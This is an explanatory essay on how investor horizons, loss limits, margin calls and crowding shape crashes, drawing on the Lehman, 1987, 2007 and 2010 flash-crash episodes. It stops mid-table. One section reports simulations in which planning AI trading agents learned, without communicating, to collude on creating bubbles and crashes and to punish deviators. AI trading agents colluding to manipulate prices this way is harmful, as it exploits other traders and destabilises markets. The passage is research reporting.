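*Heterogeneous Gain Learning and the Dynamics of Asset Prices* (LeBaron, 2010) presents a later and fuller simulated market, with 16,000 agents trading over 200,000 weeks, or almost 4,000 years. Each week, every agent forecasts the stock's return and risk and divides its wealth between stock and cash. Some agents follow recent trends, and others expect the price to fall back when it is high relative to the dividend. A third group bets on very short-term patterns. The rest hold a steady position based on long-run averages.

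The agents update their estimates as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + g × (latest observation − old estimate)

The gain, g, is 1 − 2^(−1/m), where m is the half-life of the agent's memory in weeks. An agent with a half-life of one year gives a year-old observation half the weight of today's and has a gain of about 1.3%. A half-life of fifty years lowers the gain to 0.027%.

The difference matters most for estimates of risk. A typical weekly move in LeBaron's main run is about 3.5%. If the price falls by 20% in one week, an agent with a one-year memory raises its estimate of the variance by about 41%, and an agent with a fifty-year memory by less than 1%. Agents hold less stock when they expect more variance, so the short-memory agent tries to sell after the crash, while the long-memory agent hardly changes its position.

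LeBaron ran the market with three populations of agents. When all the agents had half-lives of 40 years or more, prices settled, and returns were independent from week to week and roughly bell-shaped. When half-lives ranged from one to fifty years, the price climbed slowly far above its fundamental value and then crashed, much as in real markets. When they ranged only from one to five years, the price shot up and crashed almost as quickly, but soon returned to its usual ratio to dividends.

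The calmest market had little variety in horizons, and adding agents with short memories made it crash. This counts against the idea that a mix of horizons is stabilizing in itself, but memory length wasn't the only difference between the runs. LeBaron also raised the agents' risk aversion from 3.5 to 8 in the long-memory run, because volatility there was so low that they would otherwise have put as much into the stock as the rules allowed.

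The mixed market also shows how patient money can fail to help. The market crashed even though agents with steady positions held almost half of the wealth. Some agents that compared prices with dividends were eager to buy after a crash, as expected, but those with short memories for risk often held back or sold because the crash had made the stock look more dangerous. Agents that were already almost fully invested had little cash to buy with.

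The larger limitation is that all of LeBaron's agents plan only for the coming week, even though their look-back windows vary widely. The results therefore can't show whether a mix of investment horizons steadies prices.

*Forecasting stock market returns over multiple time horizons* (Kroujiline, Gusev and colleagues, 2015) models groups of investors with different horizons. Investors influence only members of their own group, but every group receives the same news, including news about price changes. When the market turns from bull to bear, the groups with short horizons turn first and those with longer horizons follow. Variety therefore spreads the turn over time but does not prevent it. This order is nearly built into the model, because it represents a longer horizon as a slower response to news.

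### Why short-horizon traders study the same things

Variety and patience may also depend on each other. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1992) argue in *Herd on the Street* that speculators with short horizons may prefer to learn what other informed traders also know. The standard view that speculators want to learn what others don't know assumes they can hold an asset forever.

Suppose a trader has time to research one of two topics about a share. One is a new factory, which nobody else is studying and which will eventually add $5 to the share's value. The other is next week's sales figure, which everyone is studying and which will move the price by $1. If she can hold the share for years, the factory is the better choice because she will earn the $5 whenever the profits arrive. If she has to sell next Friday, researching the factory will earn her nothing unless other traders find out about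 it by then, while the sales figure can earn her up to $1 if she buys before they do.

The same logic applies to information that has nothing to do with the company. If enough traders act on a chart pattern, a trader who must sell on Friday benefits from studying it too. Froot and colleagues find that there can be several such equilibria, because each trader benefits from studying whatever the others have chosen to study. They call this herding, although the traders do their own research and need not copy anyone's trades.

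Peters's fourth proposition is that traders in a crisis act on the same information. His list gives no mechanism for this, but this argument does. When horizons shorten, the variety of information in a market can fall even if the number of traders stays the same. Patience may therefore support variety, which would help explain why the two are easy to confuse. The argument is theoretical, though, and it assumes short horizons without explaining why horizons would shorten in a crisis.

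### Who sold after Lehman

Records of actual holdings provide a more direct test. Managers who run at least $100 million of American listed stocks must report their positions to the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. These reports cover pension funds, insurers, mutual funds and hedge funds, among others. *Investors' Horizons and the Amplification of Market Shocks* (Cella, Ellul and Giannetti, 2013) uses the reports from 1986 to mid-2009 to test whether institutions with short horizons sell more in a crisis, and whether their selling pushes prices too low.

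Nobody reports an investment horizon, so Cella and colleagues inferred it from portfolio turnover. For each institution and quarter, they calculated a churn ratio:

churn ratio = value of shares bought and sold ÷ average value of the portfolio

Suppose a fund with $100 million sells $20 million of one stock and buys $20 million of another in one quarter, with no change in prices. Its churn ratio is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. It has replaced a fifth of its portfolio, so at that rate it holds a stock for five quarters on average. The median institution had a churn ratio of 0.25, which implies an average holding period of two years. Hedge funds had higher ratios than endowments, pension funds and insurers. The ratio leaves out positions that a fund opens and closes between two reports, so it understates the activity of the fastest traders.

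For the Lehman comparison, Cella and colleagues averaged each institution's churn ratio from the start of 2002 to mid-2007, so panic selling in 2008 can't have affected these averages. They then scored each of 3,415 stocks by the weighted average churn ratio of its institutional owners in mid-2008, and compared the highest-scoring third of stocks with the lowest-scoring third.

Around the time of the bankruptcy, short-horizon institutions sold almost 21% of their holdings, while long-horizon institutions sold 7%. Prices followed the same pattern. The table gives cumulative abnormal returns from June 2008, which are the returns left after subtracting those predicted by each stock's usual relationship with the S&P 500.

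| Weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy | Stocks with short-horizon owners | Stocks with long-horizon owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.2% | +2.0% |
| 5 | about −12% | about −4% |
| 8 | about −22% | −0.3% |

The gap began to open ten weeks before the bankruptcy, as Lehman failed to find a buyer. It then narrowed from more than 20 percentage points in week 8 to 11 in week 15, and by week 25 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

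The rebound suggests that the selling itself had pushed prices too low. If the sellers had correctly foreseen bad news about these companies, prices should have stayed down. Cella and colleagues also found larger falls and larger rebounds for stocks with short-horizon owners in four other episodes: the crash of October 1987, the Russian default of August 1998, the losses among computer-driven funds in August 2007, and the rescue of the bank Bear Stearns in March 2008.

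### How far the Lehman comparison identifies a cause

The stocks that short-horizon institutions favoured were more volatile and more growth-oriented than those of long-horizon institutions, but they still fell and rebounded more after controlling for these and many other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in a stock's score went with a further fall of about 4 percentage points and then a further rebound of nearly 6. Around the bankruptcy, short-horizon institutions also sold stocks owned mostly by long-horizon institutions about as readily as the rest of their portfolios, so the decision to sell seems to have depended more on the institution than on the stock.

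Fast traders are unlikely to have sold because they were better informed. Yan and Zhang (2009), in *Institutional Investors and Equity Returns*, cite evidence that institutions with high turnover can predict when a company's run of rising earnings will end. But Cella and colleagues found that although purchases by short-horizon institutions predicted good returns in normal times, their sales didn't predict poor returns in normal times or in crises. The rebound is further evidence against superior information as the explanation.

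Clients' withdrawals are harder to rule out as an explanation. The effect remained after Cella and colleagues controlled for money leaving mutual funds and hedge funds, but they could not observe withdrawals precisely for other institutions. They also used an instrument, a variable that should affect prices only through its effect on horizons. They chose how closely an institution's assets had followed its past performance, since a manager whose clients leave after one bad quarter has good reason to trade for the short term. Using this instrument made the estimated effect on prices larger.

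A manager with nervous clients may sell because she fears they will leave, whatever her usual holding period, and controlling for actual withdrawals doesn't remove that fear. The instrument therefore can't fully separate a short investment horizon from a short effective horizon caused by fear of withdrawals. This hardly matters for the patience claim, since either would make a manager unlikely to bid in a crash.

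It matters more for claims about horizon compression. Cella and colleagues use each institution's pre-crisis horizon and treat it as a stable trait. They show that the stocks of impatient owners fell further, as in the comparison between markets with 70 and 30 patient investors. They don't show that patient owners became impatient, as the 10% rule makes them do in the third imaginary market.

The study doesn't test variety either. A stock owned half by pension funds and half by hedge funds could have the same score as one whose owners all hold for about two years. A test of variety would compare stocks that have the same average score but differ in how much their owners vary. The study also doesn't explain the fall of the whole market. About 23 weeks after the bankruptcy, the S&P 500 had dropped to around 700, from about 1,280 in June 2008, and abnormal returns are designed to exclude that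 drop.

The study's regressions use net sales, meaning sales minus purchases. If the 7% that long-horizon institutions sold is also a net figure, then as a group they weren't buying what the short-horizon institutions sold. The buyers must have been outside both groups, perhaps households or companies buying back their own shares. Long-horizon institutions helped by selling less, which is weaker support than the pension fund's purchases at $94.

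Other records of 2008 are consistent with this. BNY Mellon (2020), in *A look back at investor behavior following the collapse of Lehman Brothers*, reports that growth investors and alternative investors, a category that normally includes hedge funds, sold the most. Investors with low turnover stayed invested, though this does not mean they bought more.

Private wealth did not guarantee patience. The University of Michigan's *Who sells when the chips are down on Wall Street?* describes a study of anonymised tax returns from millions of Americans, which found that stock sales by people in the top income groups rose sharply after Lehman failed. Many of these people could presumably have afforded to wait. An investor's ability to hold through a crash limits how patient she can be, but she may choose to sell long before she reaches that limit.

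### Speculators that plan ahead

Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found in simulations that patient AI traders, which plan further ahead, were less safe than ones that react to the latest price.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with three main kinds of trader. Positive-feedback investors buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but constraints limit how much they can do. A few informed speculators know about changes in the asset's value, and each is large enough to affect the price.

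Suppose the asset's value rises from $100 to $105. The speculators buy together and push the price to $110. This attracts the feedback investors, whose purchases take it to $115. The speculators then sell to them at a profit, and the price falls back to $105. Speculators can also do the reverse by selling together on bad news, waiting for the feedback investors to panic, and buying the asset back for less than it is worth. Dou calls this a negative bubble, and to the other traders it would look much like a crash.

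Such a scheme is difficult to sustain without an agreement. At $115, each speculator would like to sell before the others do, and if they all expect this, they have little reason to create the bubble. Dou calls this problem time inconsistency. Punishment is also weak, because if one speculator refuses to join and no large bubble forms, the others have few profits to deny it.

The researchers used reinforcement-learning programs as the speculators. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that the basic method, Q-learning, uses a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation. After every trade, the program moves the entry for that action and situation part of the way towards the result. If the entry was $10, the result was $20 and the program gives new results a weight of one-tenth, the entry becomes $11. Goldstein calls this version reactive. The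 planning version also anticipates how a trade today will change the situation tomorrow.

The planning programs, unlike the reactive ones, learned without communicating to exaggerate a change in value and then unwind their positions together. According to Dou, the planners settled on destabilizing strategies when feedback trading was strong, and enforced them with rules that depended on the price crossing certain levels. In the team's related work on collusion, a price beyond such a level triggered aggressive trading by the other programs, which punished whichever one had deviated.

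The mechanism was known before AI trading agents existed. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets (2026)* credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify the effect of positive-feedback traders. It derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula. The Wharton simulations also show that AI speculators can discover the strategy and coordinate on it by themselves.

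The result counts against the idea that more foresight makes markets safer, but it isn't evidence against patient investors. The planning speculators have a long planning horizon but a short investment horizon, because they buy with the intention of selling as soon as the feedback investors have followed them. Likewise, an AI agent told by its owner to maximise profit over five years doesn't have to hold any asset for that long.

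Variety does less than patience to stabilize the market here. The planners need trend followers to exploit and arbitrageurs who can't trade enough to stop them. If the market contained only planners, nobody would buy at $115. It would be harder for the planners to move the price away from value if the arbitrageurs had more capital, or if other patient investors were ready to trade against the mispricing.

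Goldstein argues that these experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because people may act differently when they know they are in a laboratory and programs don't. But a simulation can mislead in other ways. Real trend followers who keep losing money may change their rules or quit, and real speculators face rivals whose methods also change. Goldstein acknowledges that no data are available on which market participants use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check whether the pattern occurs in live trading.

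## How market stress shortens horizons

The Lehman records don't show how patient investors might become impatient. Peters attributes the change to doubt about the long-term outlook, but larger daily price moves alone can take away most of the time a fund has to carry out its five-year plan, even if its forecast and plan stay the same.

### How long a loss limit lets a fund hold

Suppose a fund must sell a position if its price falls L below what the fund paid. For illustration, assume that the price has no trend and that daily moves are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The standard deviation of the total move over T days is then s√T.

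The price has to touch the limit only once to force a sale, even if it recovers later. After touching it, the price is as likely to rise as to fall, so half of the paths that touch the limit by day T end below it and half end above. The chance of a forced sale by day T is therefore twice the chance that the price is below the limit on day T, and it reaches one-half when the latter reaches one-quarter. A quarter of a normal distribution lies more than 0.674 standard deviations below the middle. The median time to a forced sale therefore satisfies 0.674 × s√T = L, or

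T ≈ 2.2 × (L/s)²

In trading days, this gives:

| Loss limit | 1% daily volatility | 2% daily volatility | 3% daily volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 | 14 | 6 |
| 10% | 220 | 55 | 24 |
| 20% | 880 | 220 | 98 |

When volatility triples, every effective horizon in the table shrinks to a ninth of its former length, even if no fund changes its forecast or copies another. A fund with a 20% limit still has a horizon sixteen times as long as one with a 5% limit, but the gap between their median sale dates shrinks from more than three years to less than five months, so the market has to absorb similar sales in much less time. For a fund with a 10% limit, the chance of a forced sale within a month rises from about 3% to 47%.

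The formula assumes that volatility stays constant and that the fund checks the price continuously. In practice, volatility often spikes and then fades, and ten days at 3% would force out only about 29% of positions with a 10% limit. If the fund checks only the closing price, the median time to a forced exit at 3% volatility rises from about 24 days to about 34, so a longer decision interval can lengthen the effective horizon a little.

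Stress usually brings falling prices as well as larger daily moves. If the share the fund bought at $100 has fallen to $94, a further fall of only $4 would reach a 10% limit, and at 3% volatility the median time to a forced sale is about four days. A fund with a 20% limit still has about eleven weeks. Higher volatility shortens all these horizons by the same factor, but a fall in price shortens them proportionally more for funds with tight limits.

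The discussion so far has treated volatility as external, but forced sales also move prices. Economists have described at least five ways these price moves can force or frighten more holders into selling.

### Loss limits that set off one another

Morris and Shin (2004), in *Liquidity Black Holes*, model short-horizon traders who each have a loss limit that the others don't know. Risk-averse long-horizon traders will buy from them, but only at a lower price for each extra share. When the price nears the limits, a sale by any trader gives the others more reason to sell.

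Suppose a trader believes that a share is worth $100. Its price is $91, and her loss limit forces her to sell if it falls to $90. If enough other traders sell, the price will drop straight through $90 and she may get only $86. She can avoid that by selling now at $91. The others face the same choice, so they may all sell even though none has reached a limit. Morris and Shin compare this to a bank run, in which depositors withdraw money because others are doing so. They find a single trigger point at which the run begins and expect a sharp V-shaped price path around it.

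Whether forced sales set off a run depends on how close together traders' limits are and how far each sale lowers the price. If the limits are $1 apart, a forced sale that lowers the price by 60 cents may not cause another, but if each sale lowers it by $1.20, every sale triggers the next. Fear can start the selling earlier, but only if the price is close enough to traders' limits that it could reach them.

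In this model, the long-horizon traders buy throughout. The traders who rush to sell had short horizons to begin with, so the model explains how their effective horizons collapse together but not how a pension fund would join the selling.

### Margin calls and rising margins

A leveraged fund's lender in effect gives it a loss limit. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, calculates how far the price can fall before the first forced sale:

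margin buffer = (1/leverage − maintenance margin) ÷ (1 − maintenance margin)

The maintenance margin is the lowest margin the lender will accept before forcing a sale. With leverage of five and a maintenance margin of 10%, the buffer is 11.1%. Using this as L in the earlier formula gives a median time to a forced sale of about 270 trading days at 1% volatility and 30 days at 3%. If the lender also raises the maintenance margin to 15%, the buffer shrinks to 5.9% and the median to about eight days. The hedge fund that got a margin call at $94 had no buffer because it had borrowed up to its lender's limit.

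Lenders often raise margins in a crisis. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, explain why this can be reasonable for each lender but bad for the market. In their model, some customers want to sell before the matching buyers arrive. Speculators buy in the meantime with borrowed money, intending to hold until the buyers come. Lenders set the margin to cover all but the worst 1% of possible losses.

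A lender that knows what the asset is worth will lower the margin when the price drops below that value, because the speculator's position has become safer. A lender that sees only prices can't tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad news. It takes the large move as a sign of more large moves and raises the margin. In the simplest version of the numerical example, the margin per share is

2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × size of the last price change)

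The price starts at $130 and speculators have $900. If the price doesn't change, the margin is about $23 per share and their money supports 39 shares. If the price drops to $100, the margin is $44 per share and the same money supports only 20, even though the shares are cheaper.

In the example, when bad news lowers the asset's value to $120, the price can settle at $120 if margins are moderate and speculators buy enough, or at about $94 if margins are high and they buy too little. If the speculators first lose $150 on something else, they can no longer support the price at $120, and only the illiquid outcome at about $94 remains. A modest loss in one business can therefore cause a sudden drop in the price of an unrelated asset.

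Two feedbacks make the drop larger. Margins rise as the price falls, and speculators who already own the asset lose money on it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen derive a formula for the price fall that results from an extra dollar of losses, which simplifies to

fall = 1 ÷ (k − l)

where k depends on the margin and on how strongly customers respond to the price, and l adds up the two feedbacks. To take arbitrary numbers, if k is 10 and each feedback contributes 4, either one alone makes the fall 1.7 times as large as it would be with no feedback. Together they make it five times as large. The formula applies only when speculators have run out of spare capital. As long as they have plenty, a small loss doesn't affect the price.

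The risk of running out of capital also affects speculators before it happens. Those who might face a margin call tomorrow keep some capital in reserve today, so they buy less even when they could buy more. This leaves the market with fewer buyers, though it doesn't shorten the holding period of any existing position.

A fund can try to protect its horizon by contract. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe how Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a large American hedge fund, estimated that in severe stress the margin on some highly rated mortgage securities could rise from 2% to 10%. It therefore negotiated loans with margins fixed for several weeks. Funds with similar strategies had no such protection, and their margins went up. LTCM's contracts protected it from higher margins for a while but not from falling prices, and it still couldn't fund its positions. Fourteen banks took it over in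 September 1998.

### Clients who withdraw after a loss

Even a fund without debt can lose capital when clients leave. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies managers who buy an asset they know is underpriced. Their clients don't understand the strategy and judge it by recent returns. When the asset's price falls further, the expected profit rises, but the clients see only a loss and some withdraw.

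In their example, an asset worth $1.00 trades at $0.90 and the managers have invested all of their $0.20 in it. Other traders then become more pessimistic, by enough to lower the price by 10 cents if the managers could keep their funds at $0.20. For every 1% that the managers lose, their funds shrink by 1.2%, which is the loss itself plus withdrawals of 0.2%. The price drops to $0.76 and the managers have $0.16 left. Changing only the clients' response in the same equations gives:

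| Funds lost per 1% investment loss | New price | What the managers do |
|---|---|---|
| None, because clients replace the losses | $0.80 | Buy 12.5% more |
| 1%, with no withdrawals | $0.77 | Keep their holding |
| 1.2% | $0.76 | Sell 4% |
| 2% | $0.72 | Sell 25% |

The managers sell as the price falls only if clients withdraw money and the managers have little or no cash in reserve. In the original example, where withdrawals are mild, most of the extra price fall occurs because the managers cannot replace their losses, and withdrawals add less than a cent. Withdrawals make a large difference only when clients are much more nervous.

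Contracts can also lengthen the effective horizon. Some hedge funds stop clients from withdrawing for one to three years, and a closed-end fund never has to repay its investors on demand. Shleifer and Vishny note that such arrangements are uncommon because clients don't want to be stuck with a bad manager. In 1993, closed-end funds held $20 billion of American shares, compared with $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds. New money from outsiders could also stop the selling, but outsiders may not understand the asset any better than the clients do.

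Managers who sell early because they fear withdrawals shorten their investment horizon by choice. They may also start to doubt their strategy. Shleifer and Vishny point out that a manager who thinks the world keeps changing will rely on a short run of recent data, so a few bad months can change her mind. A short look-back window can lead to the kind of doubt that Peters describes.

### The fear of selling last

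An investor with no loss limit, debts or clients may still fear needing cash before prices recover. *Liquidity and Financial Market Runs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2004) shows how this fear alone can cause a run. Investors who sell during the run get, on average, a price from the middle of the fall. Those who wait and then have to sell get the price at the bottom, when market makers already own more shares than they want.

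Suppose ten investors each own one share. The first share sold fetches $100, and each sale lowers the price by $1, so the tenth fetches $91. If everyone sells today in random order, each can expect $95.50. An investor who waits while the other nine sell will get $91 if she needs cash early and $100 if she doesn't. She does better by selling today if her chance of needing cash early is more than one-half. If none of the others sell, waiting costs her nothing.

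Suppose the market makers have so little capacity left by the end that the tenth share sells for only $80. The average price during the run is then $94.40, and selling is better if the chance of needing cash is above 28%. The run therefore depends on both what the others do and the market makers' capacity, and it becomes more likely as that capacity shrinks.

According to Bernardo and Welch, the fear of future cash needs causes the run, rather than the needs themselves. This makes the mechanism hard to detect, because investors sell before the margin calls or withdrawals they fear. A researcher looking for those events might find few of them before the sales.

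### Common risk limits

Banks and funds often limit their value at risk, the loss that a position should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. A $100 million position with a daily volatility of 1% has a value at risk of about $2.3 million. If volatility rises to 3%, the value at risk rises to about $7 million, and a trader whose limit is $2.3 million has to sell two-thirds of the position, even if the price hasn't fallen below what she paid.

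When many firms follow this rule, how closely their sales coincide depends partly on their look-back windows. After a 5% move in a market that usually moves by 1% a day, a trader who estimates volatility from the past 20 days has to cut her position by about a third, while one who uses the past 250 days has to cut hers by less than 5%.

*The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) simulated a market with and without a value-at-risk limit. With the limit, prices were lower on average and volatility was higher. An earlier version of the argument, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001), found that widespread use of such limits also made price troughs deeper and longer. The limits rely on past data and ignore how the traders' own sales affect future data.

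The amount of volatility that each round of sales adds determines whether the selling dies out or keeps growing. If a rise in estimated volatility leads to sales that add half as much again, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total rise is twice the original. If each round adds more than the previous one, the process continues until the constrained traders have little left to sell. This is more likely when they own a large part of the market and use the same short window to estimate volatility. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites estimates that up to $2 trillion is under some form of volatility management, though the rules and windows vary.

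### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. By then, Kohli reports, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, which used formulas to sell shares, or futures on them, as prices fell. The aim was to keep a portfolio from losing more than a chosen amount.

In one simple version of portfolio insurance, a fund with $100 million sets a floor of $80 million and keeps three times the difference between its total value and the floor in shares, which comes to $60 million. If share prices fall by 10%, it has $54 million of shares and $94 million in total. Three times the new difference is $42 million, so it has to sell $12 million of shares, a fifth of its original holding. If every insured portfolio in 1987 had followed this version, a 10% fall would have required sales of $12–18 billion. A few institutions did much of the actual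 selling.

Effective horizons shortened in 1987. The owners of an insured portfolio could plan to hold shares for decades while their formula sold a fifth of them within days. They didn't need to doubt the long-term outlook, and they had given the instruction to sell before the crash. The crowding came mostly from many investors using the same kind of selling rule. The formulas protected broad portfolios, so their sales hit the market as a whole more than any particular group of shares.

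The horizons of many market makers shortened too. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that thirteen New York Stock Exchange specialist units, which are responsible for keeping trading orderly in particular shares, had no buying power left by the end of that day. They had lost money and held more shares than usual, and their lenders were asking for more collateral. One New York bank raised its margins for certain borrowers from 20% to 25%, so the same capital could support a position a fifth smaller than before. The margin on a stock index future rose from $5,000 to $15,000 per contract. At least a dozen market makers outside the exchange closed.

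The two kinds of selling pressure are hard to separate. Specialists with ample credit could have absorbed more of the portfolio insurers' sales, and smaller sales would have left specialists with more credit. Neither pressure explains what started the fall, because portfolio insurance formulas sell only after prices have dropped. Share prices also fell heavily in countries with little portfolio insurance, so the formulas can't be the whole explanation.

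### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In August 2007, computer-driven equity funds with similar positions cut their leverage together, according to Kohli's summary of research by Khandani and Lo. Brunnermeier and Pedersen believe funding affected prices in this episode more than changes in fundamental value did.

These funds typically buy shares that their models rate as cheap and sell short an equal amount of shares rated as expensive. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, $400 million of purchased shares and $400 million of short positions. If the purchased shares fall by 1% and the shorted shares rise by 1%, the fund loses $8 million. To return to its original leverage of eight, it has to cut its positions to $736 million in total by selling about $32 million of the cheap shares and buying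 back about $32 million of the expensive ones.

Those trades push both groups of prices further against every fund with similar positions. The effect on a broad stock index may be small, because sales of some shares offset purchases of others. A fund could therefore be in serious trouble on a day when most investors noticed nothing unusual.

The main problem in August 2007 was crowding. Funds that cut their leverage also had shorter effective horizons, since they closed trades they would otherwise have kept. But the losses can be explained without any change in how long managers wanted to hold. Cella and colleagues found that shares with short-horizon owners fell further and rebounded more in this episode. This doesn't settle whether managers wanted to hold for less time, because those owners already traded fast and may have held the most crowded positions.

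Crowding and short horizons make each other worse. When a hundred funds hold the same shares, one fund's forced sale lets the others buy at a lower price if they can wait, but it could force them to sell too if they are close to a margin call. Funds close to a margin call pose less danger if their positions have little in common, although a shared lender could still connect them.

### Cause or result

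A shorter horizon is a cause of a price fall, and not only a result of it, if the price would have dropped less had the same holders been free to wait.

Suppose a company admits to fraud and its shares, previously thought to be worth $100, are now worth $60. The price drops to $60, and every holder with a loss limit sells at that price to buyers who think it fair. Recorded holding periods fall sharply, but the loss limits don't affect the price. Now suppose the news justifies a fall only to $92. That fall shortens horizons by triggering loss limits at $93, and the forced sales push the price down another $12, to $80. It recovers to $92 over the next month.

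Many crises are probably of this mixed kind, so asking whether horizons shortened before or after prices fell can be misleading. In 1987, the formulas could not have caused the first part of the fall, but they could have caused much of the rest. In 2007, if one fund began selling to raise cash for losses elsewhere, its shortened horizon caused the other funds' first losses. If instead the funds' shared models had stopped working, bad forecasts caused the first losses, and shorter horizons only added to them.

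A rebound helps estimate how much of a fall came from selling pressure, but it doesn't identify the kind. One careless large order or market makers withdrawing for a few minutes can produce the same V-shaped path. Later good news can also lift a price that had fallen for sound reasons.

A better test would start with an event that shortens some holders' horizons but is unrelated to what they hold. For example, a bank might lose money on property loans and raise margins for all its hedge fund clients. A researcher could compare two similar groups of shares, one held mainly by this bank's clients and the other by clients of other banks. If shorter horizons cause falls, the first group should drop further after the margin increase, with the bank's clients as the main sellers, and the gap should close as funding returns. If the two groups fall equally, the clients' sales accompanied the fall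 without deepening it. The researcher would need the time of each margin call and each sale, which quarterly reports don't include.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite work by Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino on convertible bonds, which their owners can exchange for shares. When the hedge funds that normally trade these bonds lost capital, prices moved away from the bonds' fundamental value. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also cite a finding that the liquidity of New York shares moved together more closely when the same specialist firm handled them, especially if the firm had little capital. Both results suggest that the finances of a few intermediaries can affect prices and liquidity. But the effect could be much weaker in a major stock market, because a large company's shares have many more natural buyers than convertible bonds do.

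Novotny simulated the same market with and without forced sales. The market had 30 leveraged holders, 10 market makers and background traders who placed orders at random around a reference price. That price could be the asset's true value, the current market price or a mixture of the two. Some of the orders followed recent price moves, which Novotny calls herding.

When background orders were fully tied to true value, a temporary burst of selling pushed holders past their margin limits 89 times, all during the burst, and the price then recovered. When the orders followed the market price instead, holders with leverage of eight breached their limits thousands of times without any outside shock, and one side of the order book was empty about two-thirds of the time. Forced sales sustained themselves over long runs only when the orders had almost no link to true value.

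The effect of leverage also depended on herding, the share of orders that followed recent price moves. When no orders did, leverage made no difference to how often one side of the book was empty. When 30% did, leverage made this much more common, provided that the link to true value was weak. When 50% did, herding alone emptied one side of the book in most runs, and adding leverage, with its forced sales, didn't make this more common.

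The simulated market is far simpler than a real one, and nobody knows how strongly real orders depend on an asset's true value during a panic. Still, the result fits the argument about patience, because forced sellers in the simulation did lasting damage only when there were few other traders willing to buy the asset because it was underpriced.

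## Flash crashes as tests of the horizon account

A flash crash is a very large price fall that happens and mostly reverses within minutes or hours. Buyers who think the asset is cheap do turn up, since the price recovers, but it is unclear why they take so long. Flash crashes are useful for studying this delay because the value of companies rarely changes much in twenty minutes and exchanges record every trade, often with the account that made it.

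### Three causes of one chart

At least three different events could cause a share to fall from $100 to $94 in ten minutes and recover to $99 half an hour later.

One possible explanation for a flash crash is that holders shortened their horizons. People who meant to keep the share for years sold it, either by choice or because a loss limit or a lender forced them to. Another is that market makers left. Holders sold no more than usual, but the bids that normally absorb their sales were gone, so an ordinary order moved the price by dollars instead of cents. A third is that long-horizon buyers were too slow. A large seller arrived, market makers bought as much as they could carry, and investors who would have paid $94 a share took ten minutes to notice or trust the price.

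Only the shortening of holders' horizons is horizon compression, and it is what Peters's account requires. Market makers can leave, and buyers can be slow, without any change in how long anyone intends to hold. Good trading records can help to tell the three apart:

| Cause | Sales by long-term holders | Bids in the order book | What ends the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders shorten their horizons | Many holders sell far more than usual | Sales use them up | Sellers run out |
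| Market makers leave | Near normal | Their owners cancel them | Market makers return |
| Long-horizon buyers are too slow | One or a few large sellers | Sales use them up | Buyers arrive while the selling continues |

Real episodes usually mix these causes, and one can set off another. In simulations Novotny describes, when the market makers all withdrew at once, the order book thinned, but this didn't start a crisis by itself as long as other traders' orders stayed tied to the asset's true value.

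### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 then worth about $55,000 and traded on a single electronic exchange in Chicago. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their joint report. Bids for the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion before the main seller arrived.

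That seller was a mutual fund company that wanted to hedge shares it owned by selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

| New York time | E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The program starts selling, with the price at 1,127.75 |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
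| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls by a further 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds, with the price at 1,056 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75 |
| 2:45:38 | A rapid rise begins |
| about 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| 3:06 | The price reaches 1,123.75 |

Fast trading firms probably bought the program's first contracts. They built up a net position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them into the falling market between 2:41 and 2:44. In the last seconds before the pause, they mostly traded with one another, buying and selling more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds. This was nearly half of all trading in that time, but they ended up with only about 200 more contracts than they started with. The CFTC's economists called this "hot potato" volume.

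The passing back and forth also made the program sell more. If fast traders pass 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, a rule that targets 9% of volume requires selling 900 more in the next minute, even though no one new has agreed to hold any. By 2:45:28, bids remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, which the program would have sold in less than half a minute at its average pace up to then.

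### Who held the contracts, and for how long

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how they managed their positions. They identified 16 High Frequency Traders and about 180 Market Makers, who bought and sold all day and kept their positions small. The High Frequency Traders differed from the Market Makers mainly in trading about 30 times as often per account, on average. Fundamental Buyers and Fundamental Sellers ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of their trading volume. Opportunistic Traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, took larger positions than the Market Makers and changed them less often.

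| Category | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
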